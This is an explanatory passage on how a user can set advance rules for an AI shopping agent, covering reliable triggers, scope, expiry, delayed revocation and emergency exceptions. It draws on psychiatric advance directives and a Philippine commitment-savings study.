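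An instruction should name a trigger that the agent can check reliably, such as whether it is after midnight. A rule against shopping "when I'm sad" would depend on unreliable detection of the user's mood. The instruction should also name what it covers, because "Do not let me shop" could stop the agent from reordering nappies. Psychiatric agreements likewise set out beforehand when they apply, and *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry* lists ten basic requirements for them.

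An instruction that binds the user later should have an expiry date. Some people in the bipolar survey worried that a directive would stay in force after their views had changed, and an expiry date addresses this even if the user forgets about the rule. The Philippine accounts show the risk of an open-ended commitment, because only 6 of the 62 clients who chose a target amount reached it within a year. When the rule expires, the agent should ask the user during the day whether to renew it, and list the purchases it blocked.

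**Delayed revocation** means that when a user cancels a rule, the cancellation takes effect only after a waiting period. Without one, a user could delete a rule against midnight shopping at midnight and then shop. The delay should outlast the state the rule guards against, but not trap a user whose views have really changed. For midnight shopping, 24 hours covers a full day, though someone having a bad week may need longer. J-PAL (2021), a research network that studies ways to reduce poverty, similarly explains that making savings harder to reach encourages people to "cool off" before an impulsive decision.

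A determined user can still get around the rule. Ashraf and colleagues note that a client could have reached their savings target by borrowing money for five minutes, then withdrawn everything and repaid the loan, although they found no evidence that anyone did. Similarly, a user could order the jacket at 11:55 p.m.

**Emergency exceptions.** The Philippine bank released money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required documents such as a hospital bill. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. An agent cannot reasonably demand a document before booking a taxi to a hospital at one in the morning. If refusing a genuine emergency would lose the user 200 points and allowing a false one would lose 6, the agent should allow the purchase whenever the emergency has more than about a 3% chance of being genuine. The user can prevent most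 abuse by naming the exceptions in advance, such as medicine, transport or a room for the night, which would rule out a purchase like a jacket.
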